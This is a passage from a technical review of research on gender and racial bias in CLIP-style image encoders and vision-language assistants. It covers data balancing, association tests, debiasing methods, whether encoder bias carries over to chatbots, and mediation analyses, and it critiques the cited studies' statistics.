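The gaps shrank by only 12% to 28%. Indirect links may explain some of what remained. A model could link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men in other pictures. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to break such links by also removing the correlation between gender and a list of objects, including computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but left more association bias than plain balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not meet so many conditions at once. The balancing for the SigLIP model included these objects, so plain balancing might have narrowed its gaps more.

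Balancing did little harm to accuracy. It made the ordinary CLIP models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, probably because it removed mostly pictures of people, which are rare in classification tests and common in matching tests. SigLIP, which was trained on better-filtered data, improved at both. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and its top five captions included a correct one for 87.1% of the pictures in COCO, up from 86.0%. The main drawback of balancing is the computing power needed to retrain the whole encoder.

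### Association tests on 131 models

Most developers choose a pretrained encoder, so they need to know which ones are less biased. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) used 26 association tests to compare 131 CLIP models. The tests are based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair a group with pleasant or unpleasant words.

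Each test uses two sets of targets, X and Y, such as pictures of flowers and of insects, and two sets of attributes, A and B, which are pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures. For each target w, the researchers compute how much closer it lies to the pleasant set:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

They then compare the two sets of targets:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / SD of s over all targets

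Suppose two flowers score 0.06 and 0.04 and two insects score 0.00 and −0.02. The averages differ by 0.06 and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.037, so d is 0.06 divided by 0.037, or 1.6. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare models with different ranges of similarity, but a very small difference can produce a large d if the scores vary little.

The social tests replace flowers and insects with white and Black Americans, women and men, or young and old people. A positive d means the group named first is closer to the pleasant set, as the researchers expected from studies of people. d was positive in 79% of the 3,406 results. The effects were largest for flowers over insects and musical instruments over weapons.

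In a regression on all the results, the choice of training dataset had a significant effect on d, but architecture, number of weights and amount of data did not. Compared with models trained on CC12M, a small collection whose makers had replaced people's names with "person", models trained on LAION data scored 0.33 higher. Those trained on DFN, which a neural network had filtered for quality, scored 0.61 higher than the CC12M models. A filter that keeps the image-text pairs most useful for standard tests can easily discard pictures that contradict a stereotype.

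However, the regression also includes flowers and weapons. A better model should associate flowers more strongly with pleasantness, and models trained on DFN are among the best. Part of the 0.61 may therefore reflect model quality rather than social bias.

The same objection applies to the finding that bias often rises with performance. The correlation between d and performance, averaged over the combinations of pictures and text, was 0.56 for flowers and 0.78 for instruments. Ghate and colleagues report a significant increase for race in only one of the four combinations (0.35). Two combinations had negative correlations for gender (−0.51 and −0.27). The researchers interpret these as a growing preference for men, but the average gender score favoured women, so a lower score could also mean less bias.

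In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) stopped using association tests because small changes to the wording changed the effect size d too much. Ghate and colleagues tried to fix this by using words and pictures that people had rated for pleasantness, but the variance of d fell by only 4.8%.

Filtered data can look much better under another definition of bias. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, used 194 models to classify celebrities as blond or not, and scored each model by its accuracy on the group it classified worst, usually blond men. Models trained on the 5-billion-pair version of DFN had the highest average score, at 86.2%. The two studies are compatible because one measures accuracy and the other association, and these can differ, as with System A at the start of this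 report.

### From vectors to search results

CLIP can be used for image search without further training. The program compares the query's vector with each picture's vector and returns the pictures whose vectors are closest. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) used two CLIP models and BLIP-2 to test how closely bias in such results follows bias in the vectors.

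In one experiment, they took 1,000 pictures of faces from each of six groups, such as Black women. For each picture, they computed an association score from its similarity to 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest matches to the picture from about 20,000 sentences, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged how positive the words in those 500 sentences were. They correlated the association scores with these averages over the 1,000 pictures in a group. Across 114 such analyses, which also covered searches from text to pictures, the average correlation was 0.83.

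The average standardised association score was −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for white women and white men, and 1.21 for Asian women.

A correlation of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because both measures come from the same similarities between pictures and words. A picture close to the 25 negative words will almost inevitably retrieve other negative words. The correlations are also calculated within each group, so they don't measure how far a difference between groups carries over. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully establish cause. They respond to the objection that the result is trivial by pointing out that the correlations vary; for Asian men in one BLIP-2 experiment, the correlation was only 0.51.

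Search involves no later training that could add or remove a bias, unlike the classifiers that Steed and colleagues fine-tuned. A chatbot has a connector and a language model after the encoder, so evidence from search doesn't settle whether the encoder's bias reaches generated text.

### Prompts that hide gender from an adversary

Researchers who can't train an encoder again have tried to correct a finished one. Berg and colleagues left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and learned two extra vectors, which they put in front of every text query. The training is adversarial, like that of the Twitter chatbot. CLIP compares pictures of faces with queries such as "a photo of a smart person", and a discriminator, or adversary, guesses each person's gender from the similarity scores alone. In effect, the extra vectors minimise

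λ · L_itc − L_adv

where L_adv is the adversary's loss and L_itc is CLIP's usual contrastive loss on captioned pictures. Without L_itc, the extra vectors could satisfy the objective by making all the scores alike, and the search would no longer work.

Debiasing lowered MaxSkew, the measure of unequal search results from the start of this report, from 0.233 to 0.113. This means that one gender's overrepresentation in the top 1,000 results fell from roughly 26% to about 12%. ImageNet accuracy fell by about 1%. The share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right picture in its top five rose from 85.9% to 88.5%. This gain came from the extra training on captioned pictures, which alone raised the share to 90.6%, so debiasing lowered it by about two points.

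The effect only partly carried over to other tests. Training on gender also reduced racial skew by 40%. On faces from a different collection, gender skew fell by 37%, but a second measure of bias rose by 17%.

### Removing part of a direction

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, need no training and no labelled pictures. For a query such as "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes several male and several female versions. The average vector of each set stands for that gender, and the difference between the two averages gives a gender direction. The method splits the original vector e, which has length 1, into a part along this direction, e∥, and a part at right angles to it, e⊥. The corrected vector is

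u = α · e∥/‖e∥‖ + √(1 − α²) · e⊥/‖e⊥‖

If α is 0, the gender part disappears. If α equals ‖e∥‖, the vector stays as it was. Lian and colleagues choose the value between these at which

α / ‖e∥‖ = (1 − cos(u, e)) / (1 − ‖e⊥‖)

The left side of the equation is the fraction of the gender part that remains, and the right side is the change in the vector's meaning as a fraction of the change that complete removal would cause. "Closed-form" means that an explicit formula solves this equation. For example, if the gender part has length 0.3, α is about 0.116, so the method leaves 39% of the gender part in place.

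An earlier projection method, *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), corrects only the text. According to Lian and colleagues, it removes the whole vectors for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", which also removes part of the meaning of "doctor". CLIP-clip, also an older method, deletes the individual numbers in CLIP's vectors that carry the most information about gender. The table compares all these methods on image search. Skew is measured by gender for Flickr30K and by combinations of gender and skin tone for COCO.

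| Method | Skew, Flickr30K | Right picture in top five, Flickr30K | Skew, COCO | Right picture in top five, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| Learned prompts | 0.129 | 87.2% | 0.128 | 77.2% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| Earlier projection, text only | 0.141 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 74.5% |
| Closed-form projection | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

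The closed-form method reduces skew about as much as CLIP-clip and loses far less accuracy. It still loses 2.7 points on COCO, because its guarantee limits how far the vectors move, not how many searches fail. The learned prompts do worse here than in the tests by Berg and colleagues, perhaps because they were trained on faces and these collections show whole scenes.

When CLIP classified people's occupations, the largest gap in accuracy between men and women fell only slightly, from 49.8 to 47.5 points. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports that CLIP's predictions differed significantly by gender for 19 of 42 occupations.

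Rankings of these methods also depend on the model and the images. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026), CLIP-clip raised the gender skew of a smaller CLIP model from 0.138 to 0.253 in a test on a different dataset from the one used for debiasing. Stronger corrections can reduce bias further but also reduce accuracy more. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), a moderate correction to CLIP's image side lowered a bias score from 18.8 to 14.2 and accuracy on an easy classification test from 99.5% to 97.5%. At full strength, the correction lowered the bias score to 10.6 and accuracy to 59.1%.

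Much of this work is of limited use to chatbot builders, who usually keep CLIP's image encoder and discard its text encoder. The learned prompts and the earlier projection change only the text side, so the chatbot would receive the same image vectors as before. The closed-form projection is more promising, since applying it to the images alone still lowered the skew on Flickr30K from 0.203 to 0.134. But it corrects the single vector that CLIP compares with a caption. A chatbot typically receives a separate vector for each small square of the image, and nobody has shown that the correction works on those.

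## Ten image encoders attached to the same language model

Ghate and colleagues found that CLIP's bias carries over to image search, where no language model follows the encoder. Ramos and colleagues tested whether the bias also carries over when a connector and a language model follow the encoder, by building ten systems that differed only in their CLIP encoder. They found no reliable link between an encoder's bias and the bias of the system built on it, and concluded that the encoder's bias is largely irrelevant. This is the most direct test so far, but ten systems are too few to support such a broad conclusion.

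### Building the ten systems

Ramos and colleagues started with 29 encoders from the OpenCLIP project. The encoders differ in architecture, training dataset size and the number of examples processed during training.

Ten encoders with similar accuracy can still differ a lot in bias. In an extreme example from Sarridis and colleagues, two encoders both classify about 83% of ImageNet pictures correctly. But in a test with cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, one correctly classified about 86.4% of the pictures in its worst group and the other only about 31.2%. The test doesn't involve people, but it supports the idea behind the selection.

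The two-layer connectors were trained first on captions, then on questions and answers about pictures and on machine-written instructions and responses. In both stages, Phi-3 predicted the words from the connector's output vectors, and training adjusted only the connector's weights to reduce the prediction errors.

### Measuring bias before and after

Ramos and colleagues measured unequal quality and association separately, in the encoders and again in the finished systems.

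| Where | Measure | Kind of bias | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Divergence between groups in finding the right caption | Unequal quality | PHASE, COCO |
| Encoder | MaxSkew@1000 | Association | FairFace |
| System | Divergence between groups in correct answers | Unequal quality | VQAv2 |
| System | Divergence between groups in caption quality | Unequal quality | COCO |
| System | Directional bias amplification | Association | VQAv2 |
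| System | Gender or skin tone revealed by captions, compared with people's captions | Association | COCO |

For the first measure, CLIP ranks captions for each photograph. For each group, Ramos and colleagues count how often the correct caption is in the top five, then compare the groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as with System B at the start of this report. If an encoder succeeded for 80% of lighter-skinned people and 76% of darker-skinned people, the divergence would be about 0.0003, and it would be the same if the two percentages were reversed.

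MaxSkew, calculated here from the 1,000 faces that best match each description, also does not show which group is over-represented. An encoder that favours men and a system that favours women could therefore have the same score.

### Twenty-eight correlations

For every combination of an upstream measure, a downstream measure and a group attribute, Ramos and colleagues ranked the ten encoders and the ten systems by bias and computed Spearman's rank correlation:

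ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an encoder's rank and its system's rank, and n is 10. If both rankings are the same, ρ is 1, and if they are unrelated, it is near 0.

None of the 28 correlations was significant, and most were weak. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the system, which are related but different. This is poor evidence of transfer, because if nothing transferred and the 28 tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be more than 80%.

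Ramos and colleagues also compared the direction of the gaps. An encoder that did better on lighter-skinned people did not reliably produce a system that did better on them, and the same was true of gender.

These results are equally poor evidence that nothing transfers. With ten systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about three times in ten, compared with nearly eight in ten for an experiment with all 29 encoders. Ramos and colleagues could have kept all 29 and adjusted for accuracy in the analysis, but they would have had to train 19 more connectors.

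Noise in the measurements makes a real correlation look weaker still:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation · √(R_encoder · R_system)

where each R is the correlation that a bias measure would have with itself on a new set of pictures. If both were 0.6, a perfect link between encoder and system would show up as a correlation of about 0.6, just too low to be significant.

Another experiment by Ramos and colleagues suggests that noise is a real problem here. They sorted the PHASE photographs into groups of similar pictures, such as sports or people with guitars, and measured the bias of all 29 encoders again within each group. The new ranking clearly resembled the overall one only for watermarked photographs, with a correlation of 0.59 for gender. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. Some of these groups may contain little more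 than 100 pictures, so part of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

A correlation also can't detect a bias that all ten encoders share. If all ten linked women in scrubs with "nurse" equally strongly, and every system repeated the link in full, the correlation could still be zero. A shared bias is plausible here because all ten encoders learned from LAION's web pictures, and Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues found that bias in CLIP models depends on the choice of training dataset. The experiment therefore did not vary the factor most likely to affect bias.

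### Do the encoders become alike?

Ramos and colleagues attribute their result to convergence. Phi-3's weights are fixed, so each connector has to learn to produce vectors that Phi-3 can already use. They argue that with enough training, all ten connectors will produce much the same vectors, regardless of the encoder. The remaining differences in bias between the systems would then be random variation.

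To test this, they used each encoder's vectors to calculate the cosine similarity between every two photographs in PHASE, then compared the encoders' lists of results. The average similarity between two encoders' lists was 0.940, with a standard deviation of 0.017. When they repeated the calculation with the connectors' output, the similarity rose for every pair of encoders. The average was 0.994, and the standard deviation fell to 0.003.

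This looks decisive, but 0.994 can mean very little. Suppose two systems give these similarities for three photographs:

| Invented results | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and doctor | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Nurse and dog | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Doctor and dog | 0.85 | 0.85 |

System A places the nurse closest to the doctor, and System B places her closest to the dog. The ordinary correlation between the two lists is −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.995 because all the numbers are positive and close together. Ramos and colleagues name cosine similarity as their measure and seem to have used it to compare the lists too. If so, the rise to 0.994 could mean that the connectors came to arrange the pictures in similar ways, or only that each connector placed its pictures closer together.

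Crowding is plausible, since *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that picture vectors occupy a narrow cone inside frozen language models, although the effect is weaker for typical tokens. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) replaced the connector's output with random noise in 13 models. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points, but four standard scores for the similarity between pictures and text didn't consistently distinguish the noise from real pictures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the language model's own weights, which push both kinds of vectors in the same directions. That effect can't explain the 0.994, which Ramos and colleagues measured before the vectors entered Phi-3, but it is a reason not to accept a high similarity score without a control.

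Counting neighbours would be a better check. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) listed each picture's nearest neighbours among the encoder's vectors and counted how many were still its neighbours after the connector. In LLaVA, an assistant with the same basic design as the ten systems, at most 61.6% were. Connectors evidently rearrange pictures a good deal, as the convergence account requires. Counting the neighbours that two of the ten systems share would show whether their connectors rearrange pictures in the same way, and crowding alone would not raise the count.

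It is also doubtful that the connectors' output ends up in the language model's own space. In three LLaVA-type models, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that this output was almost at right angles to the word vectors. *LatentLens* (2026) attached CLIP and SigLIP to the same language models, and the two encoders were still distinguishable halfway through the models. The distribution of similarities between picture vectors and text often had two peaks with CLIP and mostly one with SigLIP. The ten connectors could still converge on some region away from the word vectors, and ten CLIP models probably differ less from each other than CLIP and SigLIP do.

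Another possible explanation is that many answers hardly depend on the picture. In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) found that LLaVA's predictions of the correct answers improved almost as much without the picture as with it during instruction tuning. Phi-3's weights did not change, so training can't have had this effect on it, but it could already guess some answers from the question alone. Changing the encoder would make little difference to those answers.

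Ramos and colleagues did not train any systems with an unfrozen language model, so they can't tell whether freezing Phi-3 caused the convergence. Ten connectors that learn to produce the same captions for the same pictures might become alike even if the language model were not frozen.

More importantly, if the ten systems converged, they would still be biased, but equally so. If an encoder gives nearly the same vectors for two darker-skinned people whom a person could easily tell apart, training the connector cannot restore the lost detail. The connector can learn to disregard a stereotyped association, but only if the captions and answers used to train it reward doing so, and they contain stereotypes too.

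### Overwriting a pretrained bias

Ramos and colleagues cite *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) as support for convergence. Wang and Russakovsky studied networks that only classify pictures. They gave one network a strong bias by training it to tell men from women, and trained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to recognise one of 11 other features, and compared how often each network wrongly detected the feature in women and in men.

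The network trained on gender was more biased than the most biased control for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags, but not for the other seven features. The pretrained bias mattered most when the feature was hard to see and strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data. With more data, the networks became equally biased, after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

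Changing the mix of photographs was even more effective. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags, and Wang and Russakovsky raised this share in the fine-tuning data only. The table shows the results for a network that another team had pretrained on unlabelled pictures. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random picture with eyebags above a random picture without them.

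| Women's share of people with eyebags | False alarms, women minus men | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | −27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | −5 points | 0.85 |

At 40%, the bias had almost disappeared, and accuracy fell slightly. Developers who can't collect more pictures can weight the existing ones differently in training, which reduced the gap from 45 points to 17.

The approach also works for groups that were underrepresented in the pretraining data. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of household objects in photographs from homes around the world, and one pretrained on a more diverse collection recognised 13.1%. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of such photographs in the ImageNet network's fine-tuning data from 10% to 20%, or about 13 more pictures out of 128, it recognised 21.7%. A developer with a limited budget would therefore gain much more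 from adding those photographs than from switching to a new encoder.

But Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer of their networks, while Ramos and colleagues froze the encoders. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that this choice makes a large difference. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and pretrained a network on the result, so it learned to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the network to new tasks and tested whether adding the square to a picture still caused mistakes.

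When Salman and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the square still caused mistakes, even with squares spread evenly across all categories in the new training data. Retraining every layer on such data removed the bias. They found a similar result with a social bias. A network trained on pictures mostly of old men and young women still tended to call men old after they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

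Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze the encoder. If so, bias should be expected to survive in the ten systems, whose encoders are also frozen. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a two-layer connector trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn to ignore more than a single layer can. But the overwriting experiments give little support to the claim that a frozen encoder's bias is irrelevant.

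In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) studied tasks closer to a chatbot's. They tested three families of models that learn from pictures and text together, and left frozen language models to future work. How much a model amplified bias after pretraining did not predict how much it amplified bias after fine-tuning, which agrees with the result from the ten systems.

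Cabello and colleagues also pretrained the models for one more round on captions with gender-neutral words, such as "A person walking their dog", before fine-tuning them as usual. This had no consistent effect on bias amplification in the fine-tuned models. On one set of questions, it lowered the score for one model, ALBEF, and raised it for another, BLIP. However, the extra round usually narrowed the differences in accuracy between pictures of men, women and people of unstated gender, both in question answering and in retrieval. A change in pretraining can therefore affect the fine-tuned model even when bias scores before and after fine-tuning don't correlate. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

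### Changing the encoder's output in a finished system

No one appears to have repeated the ten-encoder experiment in 2026, with the language model frozen or unfrozen. The closest test, in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, covers two assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, whose developers had also trained the language model. The researchers altered the encoder's output and left the rest of the system unchanged, rather than swapping encoders.

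The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the image encoder's output. This network rewrites each vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active for nearly all pictures of one gender but not for the other, set them to zero, and converted the result back into an ordinary vector. The assistant received a mixture of the altered vector and the original.

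The bias measure was the share of questions about jobs, skills and character for which the model's probability of answering "yes" differed significantly between pictures of men and pictures of women. In InternVL2, this share fell by 40% to 50%. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5, along with its score on MME, a test of general ability.

| Share of the altered vector | Questions with a gender difference | MME score |
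|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 1,440 |
| 60% | 50% | 1,454 |
| 100% | 41% | 1,152 |

A moderate change reduced the bias without harming general ability, while the full change made the assistant clearly worse. The encoder's output evidently affects how differently these assistants answer questions about men and women. But the method removes information about gender as well as stereotypes, and an assistant that can't tell whether a picture shows a woman can't apply a stereotype about women, even one it learned entirely from text.

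A stronger experiment would attach two versions of one encoder to the same language model, one trained on ordinary pictures and the other on balanced pictures. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues have already trained such pairs, but nobody seems to have built chatbots from them. Other researchers have tried to measure how much each part of a finished system contributes to its bias. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes about 30% of the gender-bias effect in LLaVA-1.5 to the layers that process the picture, and 44% to 48% in the newer LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

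## Which part of a vision-language model carries the bias

The percentages for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT come from experiments in which researchers changed the numbers in one layer of a finished model, left the rest alone and measured how the answer changed. This takes far less computing power than exchanging whole encoders. But studies that intervene on one part of a model disagree about where the bias is. One attributed the bias to the image side, another found the language layers most important, and a third reached opposite conclusions about two models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team changed and what it counted as bias. Some of the published percentages also can't be taken literally.

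### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one part of a model, called the mediator. Suppose a chatbot says "nurse" with probability 0.6 for a photograph of a woman in scrubs and 0.3 for an edited version showing a man. The total effect of the edit is −0.3. A researcher shows the chatbot the woman's photograph again, but replaces one layer's activations (the numbers it computes) with those saved from the man's photograph. If the probability falls to 0.4, the indirect effect through that layer is −0.2. To measure the direct effect, the researcher shows the man's photograph but holds the layer's activations at their values for the woman's photograph. If the probability is 0.5, the direct effect is −0.1.

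In symbols, x is the original input, x′ the changed one, m(x) the mediator's activations and Y the output:

total effect = Y(x′, m(x′)) − Y(x, m(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, m(x′)) − Y(x, m(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, m(x)) − Y(x, m(x))

The two parts add up to the total in this example, but they don't have to, because one layer's influence can depend on the other layers.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied the method to GLIP, an object detector. GLIP is not a chatbot. It receives a picture and a list of object names, and marks the objects it finds. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion module in which the two exchange information. The bias score is

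bias = Σ |FPR(object, men) − FPR(object, women)|

where FPR, the false positive rate, is how often GLIP reports an object that isn't in the picture. For 66 kinds of object in the COCO collection, the sum was 1.434, or about 2.2 percentage points per object. In a smaller collection, PASCAL, GLIP more often imagined furniture and pets in pictures of women and vehicles in pictures of men.

Chance alone produces a positive score, because the formula ignores the sign of each difference. The team compared two random halves of the men's pictures in COCO and got a score of 0.278. The same comparison for the women's pictures gave 0.359.

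| Change to GLIP or its input | Bias score, COCO | Bias score, PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| "Man" and "woman" replaced by "person" in the text | 1.212 | 0.720 |
| People masked in the pictures | 0.967 | 0.664 |
| Remedy in the text encoder | 1.322 | 0.754 |
| Remedy in the image encoder | 1.118 | 0.694 |

On COCO, masking the people in images lowers measured bias from 1.434 to 0.967, a total effect of −0.467, or 33%. Using neutral words in the text lowers it by 0.222, or 15%. Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute about twice as much to the bias as text.

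These two changes are hardly equal, though, because a mask hides the whole person, including clothes and posture, while the neutral word removes one cue from a bare list of names. (The printed sample list contains only objects, so Weng and colleagues presumably added "man" or "woman" to it.) They acknowledge that such simple text probably makes the text side look less important. A chatbot that reads whole sentences might give a different ratio. The score of 0.967 with nobody visible is still far above chance, so much of the bias must come from surroundings that differ between pictures of men and pictures of women.

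To find the indirect effect, Weng and colleagues kept the original pictures but replaced the activations of the image encoder's attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, with those from the masked pictures. This produced about 53% of the effect of masking the pictures themselves. The same replacement in the fusion module lowered the score by up to 0.260, or 56% of the effect. By these figures, the fusion module matters about as much as the image encoder, although Weng and colleagues rank it lower.

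The two shares add up to more than 100% because the same information passes through both modules, one after the other. All of GLIP's information about a picture passes through the image encoder, so replacing the encoder's entire output would reproduce the full effect of the mask. The 53% measures how much of the information depends on the attention heads in particular, not the encoder's total contribution to the bias.

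The remedies in the last two rows of the table work like counterfactual data augmentation, but are applied while the model runs. On the image side, a program finds each face, guesses its gender, pastes in a face of the other gender and averages the features of the original and edited images. On the text side, GLIP averages the features of the original text and a copy with the gender words swapped. The text remedy cut the bias by 8%. The image remedy cut it by 22% but lowered GLIP's average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects, from 46.6 to 46.2. For someone using GLIP with plain lists of objects, the reduction in bias is worth that loss.

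### Training one side and freezing the other

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, debiased one side of a model by fine-tuning it while they froze the other, and attributed more of the bias to whichever side gave the larger improvement. They tested CLIP and PaliGemma2, a Google model that writes text about pictures. They call PaliGemma2's language model its text encoder. It has 2.5 billion weights, while the image encoder has 0.5 billion.

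The training data were captioned photographs of celebrities, with ratings for features such as smiles, fringes, beards and glasses. Kavuri and colleagues call their main method CDA, but they fine-tuned the models on the photographs whose ratings were atypical for the person's gender and didn't swap any words. They then tested whether the models could tell the gender of people at work, in photographs of one person or of two. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women, with the average accuracy in brackets.

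| Part trained | CLIP, one person | CLIP, two people | PaliGemma2, one person | PaliGemma2, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points (94%) | 30 points (56%) | 33 points (63%) | 45 points (68%) |
| Text side | 5 points (94%) | 17 points (57%) | 1 point (99%) | 7 points (75%) |
| Image side | 0 points (97%) | 8 points (58%) | 3 points (40%) | 18 points (56%) |
| Both | 0 points (97%) | 7 points (63%) | 1 point (97%) | 10 points (81%) |

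In CLIP, training the image side closed more of the gap, and in PaliGemma2, training the text side did. (The 30 points for the original CLIP may be a mistake, because the accuracies printed beside it, 41% and 65%, differ by 24.)

For pictures of one person, training PaliGemma2's image encoder narrowed the gap from 33 points to 3, almost as much as training its language model did. But accuracy fell to 40%, so the model had become about equally bad at recognising men and women. Kavuri and colleagues also subtracted a task vector from the text side of CLIP. The gap for photographs of two people was then only 8 points, but average accuracy was 6%.

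Training PaliGemma2's language model raised its accuracy for men from 46% to 98%, which looks more like learning the task than becoming less biased. The celebrity captions are full of phrases such as "this gentleman", so they train the model to name a person's gender, but they have nothing to do with occupations. Fine-tuning on an equal number of ordinary celebrity photographs might have helped just as much, but the study has no such control.

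Reducing bias by training one part of a model also doesn't show that the bias came from that part. PaliGemma2's language model generates the answer, so training it can compensate for a problem in any earlier part. CLIP's text encoder never receives the image vectors, so training it can't do this. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that training the language model had more effect because it is larger. Their results are useful for choosing which part to fine-tune, but they are weak evidence about which part the bias came from.

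### Replacing activations in chatbots

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* applies mediation analysis to eight assistants, layer by layer. The researchers took photographs labelled with a person's gender and occupation and asked questions such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo? Answer yes or no." Each assistant answered once with the correct gender in the question and once with the wrong one. While it processed the wrong-gender question, the researchers replaced one layer's activations with a mixture:

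A = α · A(correct gender) + (1 − α) · A(wrong gender)

They set α to 0.4 and reported the resulting change in the answer as a percentage of the total effect of swapping the gender word.

| Assistant | First language layer | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Three vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | 0% |

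The researchers conclude that the language layers are the most sensitive. But they changed only a word in the question and kept the photograph the same, and the language model is the part that processes the question. This test would tend to make the language layers look more sensitive even if all of an assistant's stereotypes came from its image encoder.

The figures for the vision layers are a bigger problem. LLaVA's image encoder receives only the photograph, not the question, so its activations are identical for "male nurse" and "female nurse". Swapping them can't change the answer, so the effect should be exactly zero. It is nearly zero for InstructBLIP, but for LLaVA-1.5 7B it is about 34% in every vision layer tested, the same as in the first language layer. For the 13B version it is 78%, although both versions use the same image encoder.

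The paper doesn't explain this. It attributes LLaVA-NeXT 7B's vision figures, which are even higher than those of LLaVA-1.5 7B, to a stronger image encoder. In one of its own checks, the first and last vision layers of LLaVA-1.5 scored zero, and it suggests that the relevant signals are in the middle of the encoder. Neither explanation shows how an encoder could react to a question it never receives. A constant error in the procedure seems more likely, and it may also have raised the figures for the language layers.

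InstructBLIP has a similar problem when the questions mention skin and hair but no occupation. The effect attributed to its vision layers jumps to about −0.27, more than six times the total effect of −0.04. The researchers conclude that the pattern depends on the wording of the prompt. The wording can't affect InstructBLIP's image encoder, which doesn't read the question, although its connector does.

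The rise from early to late language layers is also hard to interpret. Each language layer passes its complete output to the next, so fully replacing that output (α = 1) at any layer should restore the answer to the correct-gender question and score 100%. If the answer changed in proportion to the mixture, every layer would score 40%. The differences in the table therefore show how strongly later layers react to a partial mixture, which isn't the same as how much bias each layer holds.

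The total effect is also not itself a bias, because an unbiased assistant that always identified gender correctly would have the largest possible total effect. It would say "yes" to the correct gender and "no" to the wrong one. A measure of stereotyping would have to compare occupations, for instance by testing whether the assistant accepts "female nurse" when shown a male nurse more readily than "female doctor" when shown a male doctor.

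### Does sensitivity predict what an intervention does?

The researchers checked whether the sensitive layers are good places to intervene. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, one at a time, by scaling down some of each layer's weights. They then measured the average probability of a "yes" to the wrong-gender question, which was 0.326 before any weights were changed. The table shows the results with the weights scaled to 70%.

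| Layer weakened | Size of the indirect effect | Change in "yes" to the wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| First language layer | 0.038 | +0.043 |
| Language layer 16 | 0.069 | +0.003 |
| Last language layer | 0.076 | +0.182 |
| First vision layer | 0.039 | +0.183 |
| Vision layer 15 | 0.040 | +0.160 |
| Last vision layer | 0.040 | +0.161 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.33 between sensitivity and the effect of the intervention, and rightly warns readers not to use sensitivity to choose intervention targets. The correlation calculated from the six rows above is about −0.18, and with only six layers, neither value differs significantly from zero.

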